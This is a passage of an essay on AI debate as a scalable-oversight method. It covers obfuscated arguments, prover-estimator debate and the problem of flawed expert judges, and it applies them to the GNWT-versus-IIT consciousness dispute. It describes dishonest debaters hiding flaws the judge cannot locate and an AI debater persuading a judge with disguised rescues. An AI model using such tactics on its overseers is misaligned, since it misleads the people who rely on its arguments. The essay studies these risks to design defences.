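∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here H is the judge, and an output of 1 means yes. Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a good next statement (x₂), and so on until the judge says yes. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, this form covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

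Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some 30-digit number. There are far too many candidates to test one by one. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after about 100 rounds, only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition and subtraction and that one easy test, the judge can catch any false total, provided Bob plays perfectly.

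The judge doesn't need to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step as wrong. The judge then checks only that step. For a computation made of a million simple logical operations, the judge has to read only about 23 bits.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that both debaters have unlimited computing power, the evidence they reveal is genuine, and the judge makes no mistake in the final check. If each step of a simulation is partly random, a dishonest debater can also choose random outcomes that are plausible one at a time but almost impossible together, so no single step looks wrong. Irving and colleagues had no natural protocol for that case. They called the link to PSPACE an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in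 the class. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit debate, but it doesn't guarantee that debate will settle any particular scientific question.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, which can keep them from finding the flaw in a false argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They had already changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or exploiting ambiguous words, but they could not stop them from using obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the flaw.

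Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors by claiming that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater can use a quick mathematical test to establish that the number does have factors, so at least one of the claims must be false. But showing which one would require finding a factor, which is extremely hard. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

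Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably see through this example, because the proof of the test is visibly easier than finding the factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In their recipe for building such an argument, the debater starts with a claim to defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the claim is true, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the claim is false. The debater argues for that subclaim, then repeats the process on it. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

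Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of two honest arguments and had already found about 30 claims in each. The largest disagreement over any bottom-level claim was roughly 100% against 96%, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to still hold despite a few.

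A debater could use the same tactic against a brain-imaging result. Researchers make many choices about filters, time windows and statistics in getting from raw recordings to a published finding. A debater defending GNWT could say that one of these choices probably hid the offset response, without saying which. The opponent could not go through them all in a short exchange, and the objection might be right.

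One response is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out a protocol of this kind, in which the honest debater needs little more effort than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times. But few scientists could write out their reasons for believing a theory in that form.

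### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the shortcuts but change the opponent's job. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs roughly as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for it.
2. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each.
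3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right, and chooses a subclaim to pursue.
4. They repeat this until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the final round, the prover's reward is

reward = *d* × (*h* − *p*)

where *p* is the estimator's probability and *h* is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets *d* to +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator receives the opposite amount. In earlier rounds, the prover earns similar rewards for spotting inconsistencies between the estimator's probability for a claim and its probabilities for the parts, and the stakes rise as the debate goes on.

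Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", it has a three in four chance of gaining 0.25 and a one in four chance of losing 0.75, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" does no better. So the prover can't expect to gain from the hidden flaw without knowing where it is.

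Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with effort comparable to the prover's can, on average, stop a dishonest prover from gaining by obfuscation. The bound on that effort grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover has to offer only a few at a time. An honest prover can win too, but only under two conditions. The prover must know the right answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be stable:

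chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

where *ε* is the largest chance of error in any one subclaim and *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a *ρ* of 4, however many studies there are. A chain of reasoning is more fragile. With twenty steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 20, and a 2% chance of error in each step can mean up to a 40% chance that the conclusion fails.

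The protocol rejects honest arguments that are unstable, along with dishonest ones. This is sensible for safety, but it limits what the protocol can settle. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, though someone still has to establish that the evidence is independent. Commenting on their post, Barnes admired the mathematics but said it did not solve the original examples, because the difficulty had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rejecting both does not do that.

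Training AI systems to use the protocol has also proved difficult. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it on questions about long passages, using language models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way the models learn, and say the results do not refute the theory. They used such small models and didn't test obfuscation itself, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a strong model could do.

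### Three ways of lacking an answer

Even if prover-estimator debate worked perfectly, it would need a correct answer to the last question the debate reaches. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a source the judge can consult that always answers correctly. Mathematics has something close to such an oracle. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma by citing earlier results, and they narrow the disagreement to a single inference. The judge may be able to check that inference without understanding all its terms. Today a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, can check it instead.

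The prover-estimator theorem was wrong in its first version because of how it defined stability. Three mathematicians and computer scientists found the error, repaired it and became coauthors of the 2026 revision. Nobody had to decide how much the error counted against the original proof, because a proof with a gap of that kind fails. Cogitate's theorists had no such rule for deciding how much a failed prediction counted against a theory.

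An open scientific dispute can lack an answer in three different ways, and debate can do different things in each case.

**The answer is unknown but obtainable.** *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) sets out tests of both theories in monkeys and mice. Nobody can score a verdict on what the results will be until they arrive, after which anyone can. A debate may help the judge forecast the results, but it cannot replace the experiment.

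**The data exist, but people dispute what they mean.** Cogitate's missing offset response is an example. More recordings of the same kind might not change either side's mind, but a debate could show whether the dispute is about the data, the theory or the standard of proof.

**There may be no fact to find.** Some philosophers distinguish access consciousness (information being available for thought, speech and action) from phenomenal consciousness (what an experience feels like). *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that no measurement can establish a kind of consciousness separate from access. There could still be a fact that nobody can measure, but neither debater could give the judge anything to check. Questions about values raise a similar problem. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* doubted that a debate good at finding truth would also tell people what they ought to do, because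 researchers have no feedback signal for that.

A single dispute can contain all three kinds of question, so sorting the whole dispute into one group would be a mistake. "Is GNWT right?" contains all three, and so does the narrower dispute over the offset response.

### The offset dispute as a tree

The question "Does the missing offset response count against GNWT?" depends on at least four other questions. Each is a branch of the argument, and the branches end in different places.

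| Branch | Where it ends | Can a judge check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the predicted response missing? | A recorded datum | Yes, for the sites and methods used |
| Did participants notice the image disappear? | An experiment that could be run | No |
| Does GNWT predict a response then? | A reading of what the theory says | The published wording, yes; what the core theory implies, only partly |
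| How much should the failure count? | A judgement of weight | Only whether the judge followed an agreed rule |

The recordings are the evidence a judge could check most reliably. A judge with access to the data could rerun the analysis, or pay someone trustworthy to do so, and confirm that no prefrontal electrode showed the agreed double response. A GNWT debater might say that the method was too insensitive. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* rejects that defence, and the prefrontal responses to images appearing show that the electrodes were working. But the study could still have missed a much weaker response to images disappearing, or one in tissue that no electrode reached. The debaters could narrow the first possibility by adding artificial responses of known sizes to the recordings and seeing how small a response the analysis can find. Testing the second would require other patients or another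 method.

No one yet knows whether participants noticed the images disappear. This matters because the 2023 protocol at one point made the response depend on their noticing. A participant who had already decided that a face was not the target might have stopped paying attention before it vanished. Asking people to report each disappearance would revive the old objection that prefrontal activity comes from the reporting. Researchers could instead question people unexpectedly about the last image, much as Cogitate did in its surprise memory test. Until someone does this, the judge can check whether a proposed experiment would separate the two positions, but cannot know its result.

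On the branch about GNWT's prediction, a judge can settle what GNWT's supporters agreed to test by reading the protocol by Melloni and colleagues, which Dehaene co-authored, and the final preregistration. It is harder to settle whether the theory requires the predicted response, because one could believe that the brain broadcasts conscious information and still deny that a blank screen triggers a new broadcast in the prefrontal cortex. In its survey of theories, *Beyond Cortical Signatures* records whether each commitment is explicit or a matter of interpretation. A judge could require debaters to use the same labels, so that showing that Dehaene co-authored the protocol does not also count as showing what the theory logically implies.

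Even if the response was missing, people noticed the change, and GNWT predicted a response, someone still has to judge how badly the failure damages the theory. The failure might not support IIT, either. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that a result can decide between theories only if they made opposing predictions about it, and several theories of consciousness make no prediction about what the prefrontal cortex does when a picture disappears.

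Debate is poorly suited to questions that require weighing evidence, because it follows a single line of argument. One bad step can invalidate a whole proof, so a debater needs to win on only one point. But a scientific case often combines many weak pieces of evidence, and exposing one as weak may change very little. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could successfully attack a weak one only if its defender had overstated it. They also suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence while the other challenges any part of the summary. They noted that this works perfectly when considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but were unsure whether it works otherwise.

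An invented example suggests that the next month would be better spent in the laboratory than on another round of debate. Suppose a judge is 95% sure that the response was missing, 70% sure that participants noticed the image disappear and 90% sure that GNWT predicts a response when they do. If these are treated as independent, the chance that GNWT failed a fair test is about 60%. An experiment that made the judge 95% sure that participants noticed would raise that chance to about 81%, while a debate that removed all doubt about the recordings would raise it only to 63%. The calculation is rough, because noticing matters less if GNWT predicts a response to any change in experience, noticed or not.

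### Can expert judgement be an end point?

Demanding a measurement or a document may seem too strict, because scientists often rely on expert judgement. If specialists in electrode recordings agree that a spike in a trace is an artefact, a judge can reasonably accept that. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. A rule against unexplained expertise would exclude much of that knowledge from a debate.

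Experts can be wrong in the same direction. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. On others, human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A judge in 1880 who relied on them to settle the question would have accepted the aether, and averaging the views of more physicists would not have helped. Physicists corrected the error through the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard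 to verify, such as psychology.

Debate could make such errors worse. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in scalable oversight. A debater who wins by persuading the judge has a reason to look for those errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a partial defence. It assumes that experts are wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, may overrule the experts' answers on that fraction of questions. In the idealised game, Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever answers Bob changes.

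The defence depends on which questions *ε* covers. Experts might be right about 95% of the questions they normally meet and still be wrong about most of the strange ones skilled debaters steer them towards. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure *ε* on questions with no ground truth. One reply was that larger expert teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers to compare against. That may work for reading an electrode trace, but it is unlikely to work for deciding how much weight the offset result deserves, because leading specialists discussed that for years without agreeing. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats good human input as a separate requirement from solving obfuscated arguments. The distinction matters in consciousness research, where a protocol could expose every hidden flaw and still pass the final question to experts whose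 answer depends on which theory they already support.

A debate can end with expert judgement when the claim is narrow and technical, specialists have a record of being right about such claims, and both sides accept them as referees. The two sides could also agree in advance to let a panel decide how much weight a result deserves. This would end the argument, but the panel's ruling would be a settlement rather than ground truth, and the judge should state that in the verdict.

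### Choosing what to debate

When a branch ends in an experiment that nobody has run, a debater should be able to win by saying that the answer is unknown. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward this, but only when the debater could justify it. In their example, a debate about who wins a long game is limited to 100 moves, and a player who says the game is too long to settle can prove it by holding out for all 100. In the offset dispute, a debater could describe two possible results of the noticing experiment and show that they would lead to opposite verdicts. If the opponent can't show that one of them is very unlikely, the judge should stay undecided.

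Rewarding debaters too much for pleading ignorance would make debate useless, because almost any scientific claim rests on an untested assumption. An organiser can count how often debaters plead ignorance but cannot easily tell how often they should. Removing the unanswerable parts before the debate is safer. For Cogitate, the organiser could ask the judge to check whether the recordings met the preregistered criterion for an offset response, and whether GNWT's supporters had accepted that criterion before seeing the data. A laboratory would run the noticing experiment, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand on a rule for weighing the evidence.

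## Making each side commit, and noticing when it moves

Even if a judge confirms that no prefrontal electrode showed the agreed response to an image disappearing, a debater for GNWT can reply that the theory never required one. Supporters can change what a theory predicts without changing its name, so to weigh this reply the judge needs a record of what they predicted before the results came in, and under what conditions.

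### Why a failed prediction rarely refutes a theory

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained the difficulty in a book of 1906. A theory yields no prediction on its own. Scientists have to add assumptions about their instruments, the conditions of the experiment and the way the theory applies to the case, so any experiment tests a bundle:

if *T* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … *A*ₙ, then *O*

Here *T* is the theory, each *A* is an auxiliary assumption and *O* is the observation they jointly predict. If *O* doesn't appear, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

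One of Duhem's examples was the speed of light. Newton thought that light consists of particles, and his theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. In 1850, Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Many physicists concluded that light does not consist of particles, but Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only Newton's whole set of assumptions about how such particles behave. A different particle theory might still fit the result. (Einstein proposed light particles of a very different kind in 1905.) Duhem thought that physicists use "good sense" to choose which assumption to give up, and he offered no rule for choosing. A judge who knows less than the debaters may not have enough good sense to make that choice.

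Imre Lakatos, whose approach the Cogitate consortium followed, looked for something closer to a rule. He divided a research programme into a core that its supporters have decided not to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He considered such adjustments normal in science. An adjustment counts as progress if it predicts something new and at least some of its new predictions turn out to be true, and as degeneration if it only accommodates the result that prompted it.

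The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile an odd orbit with Newton's law of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he calculated where a planet pulling on it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity without one. A judge could not have known in advance which proposal would succeed, but could have seen that Le Verrier had said where to look both times.

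Lakatos set no deadline by which a repair must succeed, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a supporter can then always ask for more time. The judge of a debate can't wait years, so has to rely on what is already visible. The judge can check whether supporters stated the assumption before the results, and whether anyone can test it without relying on the result it explains. The judge also needs to check whether anyone changed position, because what looks like a change may be a disagreement between two supporters of the same theory.

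### What lies between the core and the recording

The most serious failure that the Cogitate consortium identified for each theory depends on a stack of assumptions.

| | GNWT's second ignition | IIT's sustained synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it | An experience is identical to a cause-effect structure |
| Location | The prefrontal cortex has a leading role in the broadcast | The structure lies mainly in posterior cortex |
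| Link to brain activity | A change in experience sets off a new ignition | Areas that contribute to the same experience synchronise |
| Detail | The ignition comes 0.3–0.5 seconds after the image disappears | The synchrony is in the gamma band and lasts as long as the experience |
| Participants | They noticed the image disappear | They kept seeing the image in the same place |
| Measurement | The electrodes could pick up the response | There were enough electrodes in early visual cortex |

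Supporters of either theory could give up the claim in any row below the first and still keep the theory's core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged this about the location, but tested locations anyway because they could not easily test the cores directly.

IIT's supporters would lose little by changing the location. Melloni and colleagues called the location an auxiliary prediction in 2023. Boly, Koch and Tononi base it on an argument about wiring in the supplement to Ferrante and colleagues. Posterior cortex has dense local connections in a grid-like arrangement, which should favour integrated information, while much of the prefrontal cortex seems to be a patchwork of separate columns. They add that any part of the prefrontal cortex with the right wiring may well contribute to consciousness. Nobody can calculate phi for a human brain, so nobody can derive the location from the mathematics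 and show that the theory's core depends on it.

GNWT's supporters also separate the claim about broadcasting from the claim about the brain. Researchers at Anthropic recently reported that the language model Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report and use flexibly, much like the contents of a workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss whether this amounts to consciousness. Claude has no prefrontal cortex, but they consider the biological details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing, though still important for neuroscience. Dehaene had already co-written a purely computational account of consciousness in 2017, so this was not a retreat after Cogitate. A GNWT debater therefore has to say whether the claim at issue is that broadcasting makes information conscious or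 that the human prefrontal cortex leads the broadcast, since Cogitate's results bear mainly on the second.

The separation should work in both directions, so if a failure in the prefrontal cortex could not have counted against the core, a success there can't count in its favour. The same applies to IIT's supporters when they cite sustained activity at the back of the brain. Debaters will be tempted to treat successes as evidence for the core but failures as evidence only against the location, and an opponent can catch this without knowing any neuroscience.

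### The second ignition, from 2023 to 2026

GNWT's supporters attached a condition to the second ignition before anyone had results. When data collection was only about half finished, Melloni and colleagues submitted a text saying they expected it "if this offset is consciously detected". But they also assumed that volunteers would keep seeing each image until it vanished, because it appeared alone at the centre and an eye tracker checked where people were looking. The final preregistration left out the condition and required a neural response at both onset and offset.

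Ferrante and colleagues applied that criterion in 2025 and treated the missing response as the most substantial challenge to GNWT. Ten months later, a different group set out its plans for animal experiments in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The group calls ignition at offset "not a direct prediction" of GNWT, because it should occur only if the animal is aware of the offset. GNWT's supporters are only weakly committed to it, and the theory can pass the timing test without it. The protocol is inconsistent on this point, because one figure caption still lists a second ignition among GNWT's predictions, and the connectivity prediction mentions ignition at both onset and offset.

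The condition was not new in 2026, but an absent offset response, which counted as a failure in Cogitate's preregistration, doesn't count as one in the animal study. A debater who says that GNWT's supporters always made the prediction conditional is leaving out the preregistration, and one who says that they invented the condition after the prediction failed is leaving out the protocol. The prediction of ignition at onset has not changed. Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction in the slides for a Collège de France lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, two days after the animal protocol appeared.

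The condition is a fair defense of GNWT only if someone can test it. In the supplement to Ferrante and colleagues, Dehaene suggests making the disappearance more interesting, for instance by having the object slip behind a screen. This is a good proposal because the result could count against GNWT. If people notice the disappearance and the prefrontal response is still missing, the condition can no longer explain its absence.

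The method in the animal protocol is weaker. A monkey can't report whether it noticed, so the team will look for signs in the recordings. If firing rates vary much more after the offset than after the onset, and fall into a low and a high cluster, the team will test for ignition only in the high cluster, because the animal may have noticed on those trials. This is close to circular, since the team would be testing for high firing on trials it selected for high firing. Finding two clusters would still be interesting, because GNWT's supporters think ignition is all or nothing. But the condition needs evidence of noticing that doesn't come from the same neurons, perhaps from the animal's eyes or behaviour.

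### From silent storage to sustained activity

The account of what happens while an image stays on the screen has also changed. In 2023, Melloni and colleagues expected virtually no prefrontal activity between the two ignitions. After the first, the brain might store the content by briefly changing the strength of connections between neurons, without the neurons having to keep firing. Neuroscientists call this activity-silent storage. The person's experience could continue during this period. In the animal protocol, ignition instead leads to active, sustained maintenance in the workspace for as long as the individual remains conscious of the image.

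This is a bigger change than the one about offset because it reverses a prediction. If a volunteer demonstrably keeps seeing a face for a second and a half, the prefrontal cortex should fall nearly silent after the first half-second on the 2023 account, but continue to carry information about the face on the 2026 account. The newer account is also unlikely to fail in its own experiment, because the response at onset is enough for GNWT to pass the timing test.

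Some of the difference may come from who wrote each paper. Dehaene co-wrote the 2023 protocol but not the animal protocol. Naccache co-wrote the animal protocol but not the 2023 protocol or the 2025 results, and Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos worked on all three. But Dehaene and Naccache wrote a joint reply to Cogitate, and the animal protocol cites that reply for its position on offset, so a disagreement between the two can't explain the change on offset.

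The evidence on maintenance is less clear. GNWT's founders had described sustained activity in workspace neurons long before 2023, and Melloni and colleagues wrote in their summary of the theory that the workspace sustains information. Dehaene and Naccache describe ignition as a shift into a sustained state. Yet Dehaene, replying in the 2025 supplement, describes a bout of activity lasting about 0.2 seconds. "Sustained" may mean only that the activity outlasts the brain's response to an unnoticed image. The supporters may have changed their minds, returned to an older view or used "sustained" in two senses, so a judge should ask them for a duration in milliseconds.

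A debater could exploit this uncertainty by mixing the two accounts. On the preregistered account, the brief prefrontal activity in Cogitate was a success and the missing response when the image disappeared was a failure. On the 2026 account, the missing response is excusable, but the brief activity is a problem unless participants stopped being conscious of the image within about half a second. To claim both the success and the excuse, the debater has to add that participants stopped being conscious of the image before it disappeared.

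### GNWT's replies

Dehaene makes that addition openly in his reply in the supplement to Ferrante and colleagues. He argues that participants probably became aware of every image, since they remembered the images later, but then started thinking about something else before the image disappeared. People can fail to see visible images when their attention is elsewhere, and it would be surprising if nobody's mind had wandered during such a long experiment. The memory test can't rule this out, because remembering a face doesn't show how long someone kept seeing it. This single assumption explains both the brief activity and the missing response, which counts in its favour.

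It does conflict with what Dehaene co-signed in 2023. Melloni and colleagues said that the workspace could turn to other thoughts while a picture stayed the same, but they also assumed that the picture remained part of the person's experience. Dehaene now calls that assumption only "seemingly innocuous". He proposes testing it with quantified introspection, in which people put numbers on their own experience, to find out how long they kept the picture in mind. If they report seeing the picture until the end, his explanation fails.

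His explanations for the missing information about orientation are more mixed. He doubts that participants were ever aware of which way a face was turned, because it never mattered to the task. But Melloni and colleagues had chosen orientation partly for that reason, and still expected to find it in the prefrontal cortex. He also argues that prefrontal neurons with different preferences lie mixed together, so a large electrode that pools tens of thousands of them will blur the detail. Recordings from single neurons can test this, and he cites earlier ones that found precise visual information in the prefrontal cortex. Blurring could explain the orientation result, but it explains the missing offset response less well, because the main test for that response measured how active each site was, not what information it carried.

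In their joint reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* (2025), Naccache, Sergent, Dehaene and colleagues stress that Cogitate confirmed some non-trivial predictions, above all that a clearly visible image sets off prefrontal activity even when it is irrelevant to the task. This is true, and critics of GNWT had doubted it. But they put the predicted time of ignition at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, while the preregistered window was 0.3 to 0.5. The wider window may have a basis in older work on the theory, but Dehaene had accepted the narrower one for this experiment. They also list content-specific synchronisation as a success, in words taken from Cogitate's abstract, although the preregistered measure of synchrony had supported neither theory.

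Naccache and colleagues also object that a study with only visible images could not test GNWT's central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This objection is better supported by the project's earlier plans. Dehaene had preferred the video game during planning because it offered that contrast, and the 2023 protocol assigned the contrast to the second experiment. A judge should accept the objection as a reason to wait for the game's results, but the predictions that GNWT's supporters agreed to test with visible images still count.

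### IIT's reply

In the same supplement to Ferrante and colleagues, Boly, Koch and Tononi accept that the study failed to confirm sustained gamma synchrony. They first attribute this to the small number of electrodes in early visual cortex, only a minority of which showed sustained activity. The consortium admits the shortage too. Denser recordings can test the explanation, and the animal study will look for the same kind of synchrony. Until then, the failure still counts against IIT, but less than it would have with more electrodes.

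They also object that the consortium departed from its preregistered analysis. The plan was to study synchrony only at category-selective sites that stayed active throughout three time windows, the last ending 1.5 seconds after the image appeared. The final analysis included sites that responded in any window, including many sites that IIT's supporters would not expect to be part of the basis of consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues list this change among their deviations and explain that too few sites met the original rule. They also say that an analysis of activated electrodes alone gave similar results. This weakens the complaint, but the analysis used so few electrodes that it is weak evidence.

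A related objection concerns how the consortium chose regions for its MEG synchrony analysis. It used broad-band responses, which may mix areas that became more active with areas that became less active, while IIT's prediction covers only active areas. Another laboratory could repeat the analysis with better-chosen regions. The objection would be more persuasive if someone had raised it before the results, especially since Boly had advised the project on methods. A dated record would show whether anyone did.

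The remaining explanations add new assumptions. Boly, Koch and Tononi suggest that the prediction "may be wrong with respect to the frequency range" and that the synchrony may occur in slower rhythms. They point to synchrony at 2–25 Hz in Cogitate's electrode data. But this synchrony lasted at most about 0.75 seconds, half as long as the longest image presentations, and the direct response to the image explained most of it. Those recordings prompted the new assumption, so they can't also test it. The assumption would count as progress if IIT's supporters named a frequency band and a duration, and then found the synchrony in new data after removing the direct response.

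Their explanation for the fading of orientation information and synchrony is easier to test. Tiny eye movements seem to become more common after an image has been on the screen for half a second. If these movements shift the image slightly on the retina, different neurons in early visual cortex respond to it, and both measures would fall even though the experience continues. This leads to a new prediction that the signals should last longer on trials when the eyes stay still. Researchers could check this in existing recordings, although only nine of the electrode patients had usable eye-tracking data.

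The reply is least specific about the prefrontal cortex. fMRI showed activity in a few areas there, and the three authors offer several explanations. The areas may add some abstract aspect to the experience of a face, merely receive signals from posterior cortex, or respond to anything that appears, or the comparison may have been too crude. With so many explanations, almost no prefrontal activity could count against IIT. The authors make one riskier claim, that people would still experience faces if the prefrontal cortex were inactive, except for any aspects it contributes. They would need to list those aspects beforehand, because otherwise the exception could cover anything a patient loses.

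### Comparing the moves

| Move | Stated before the results? | How to test it independently |
|---|---|---|
| GNWT: a second ignition requires noticing | Yes in the protocol, no in the pass criterion | Make people notice the disappearance, then look for the response |
| GNWT: people lost track of the image early | No; the protocol assumed otherwise | Ask people how long they saw it |
| GNWT: maintenance is active, not silent | Not in Cogitate's documents, though older accounts had it | Record prefrontal activity while people demonstrably go on seeing |
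| GNWT: ignition comes at 0.2–0.8 seconds | Not in this preregistration | Fix the window, then collect new data |
| IIT: too few electrodes | No minimum number agreed for the region | Record more densely from early visual cortex |
| IIT: synchrony is in slower rhythms | No | Fix the band and duration, then collect new data |
| IIT: small eye movements disrupt the signal | No | Compare trials with still and moving eyes |

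Neither camp did much better than the other. Both proposed experiments that could show them to be wrong, which Goodale and Owen leave out when they describe the theories as too flexible to fail. Both also reinterpreted their predictions after seeing the results, as Kahneman had expected. GNWT's published position has changed more, but this may be partly because its supporters have published more since 2023.

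### A commitment record

An organiser can prepare for this by keeping a commitment record, a list of each side's predictions with the date and exact wording. An entry for the second ignition might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Prefrontal activity rises above baseline 0.3–0.5 seconds after an image disappears |
| Depends on | The prefrontal cortex leading the broadcast; a change in experience setting off ignition |
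| Condition | The participant notices that the image has gone |
| Test of the condition | One unexpected question per participant about the last image, never the prefrontal activity itself |
| Counts against the theory if | Most participants noticed, the method could detect a response of an agreed size, and there was none |
| If nobody tests the condition | Neither side may count the result |
| Accepted by | Named theorists, with the date on which they accepted this wording |

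The participant gets only one question because anyone who has answered it once will start watching for images to disappear. The rule about untested conditions matters more. It would stop a GNWT debater from treating the missing response as a harmless null result and an IIT debater from treating it as a refutation of GNWT, so both would have to argue for the experiment on noticing.

If a dispute is already under way, the organiser has to build the record from old documents, which often contradict themselves. A clause that defines passing and failing should take precedence over a summary or figure caption, because people usually negotiate the clause more carefully. Otherwise, an opponent could win an easy point with the caption in the animal protocol. If a condition appears in one document but is missing from the pass criterion in another, the record should include both. The date should be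 when the wording became fixed, which can be years before publication.

Each debater then has to choose a version of the theory and keep to it. A GNWT debater might defend the account that Dehaene accepted for Cogitate or the one in the animal protocol. Debaters may switch versions, but they must say so and accept everything the new version implies. The judge can check this by comparing quotations with dated documents, much as judges in the story experiments could rely on highlighted quotations.

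Debaters should also be free to propose new assumptions, because a ban would have ruled out proposing Neptune. They should label each one as new and say which earlier assumption it replaces, what else it predicts and what data could test it. An assumption without a test may remain in the debate as a possible explanation, but the judge should give the theory no credit for it. Labelling is especially important for AI debaters because Kahneman found that he and Treisman could rescue a theory within minutes of seeing a result, and a language model can produce a dozen such rescues in seconds. If the model is rewarded only for persuading the judge, it has an incentive to choose the one the judge is least likely to recognise as a rescue.

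The record could tempt each side to commit to as little as possible, so that it has less to lose. The organiser can reduce this temptation by allowing a debater to claim a success only where the record also shows what would have counted as a failure. Dehaene makes a related complaint in the supplement to Ferrante and colleagues. He says any physiologist would have predicted that posterior visual areas respond for as long as an image lasts, because neurons there respond even under general anaesthesia. GNWT's supporters expect the same activity and attribute it to unconscious processing. If he is right, the prediction was a weak test of IIT, and its success should count only slightly in favour of IIT over GNWT.

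### Who can commit a theory?

A commitment binds only the people who make it, because no one owns a scientific theory. Ferrante and colleagues list nine people as having developed Cogitate's initial predictions, and Dehaene was the only leading supporter of GNWT among them. His agreement to the offset test is good evidence of what the theory's supporters were prepared to risk in that experiment. It didn't bind Naccache, who can disagree with it without being inconsistent. When supporters differ, the record should list each person's position under their name instead of constructing an official view.

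An AI debater has even less authority, since it defends GNWT only because someone assigned it that side. If it concedes that the missing response refutes the theory, the judge should record this as the debater's concession and check whether any theorist has accepted the same argument. The debater also cannot commit the theory to a new prediction. If it suggests, say, that the second ignition occurs in parietal cortex, the judge should treat this as the debater's proposal until a supporter of GNWT adopts it. The proposal might still be useful, so the organiser can send it to the theorists with a suggested test and ask whether they would accept the result.

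## Agreeing which predictions are decisive and how much they count

A commitment record shows a judge what each side predicted, but not how much each prediction matters. Two sides can accept the same recordings and the same list of passes and failures and still disagree about which theory did better, because each can treat its successes as central and its failures as details. To prevent this, they have to agree in advance how much each prediction counts and which ones are decisive, so that a theory's own supporters accept that failing one would count seriously against it.

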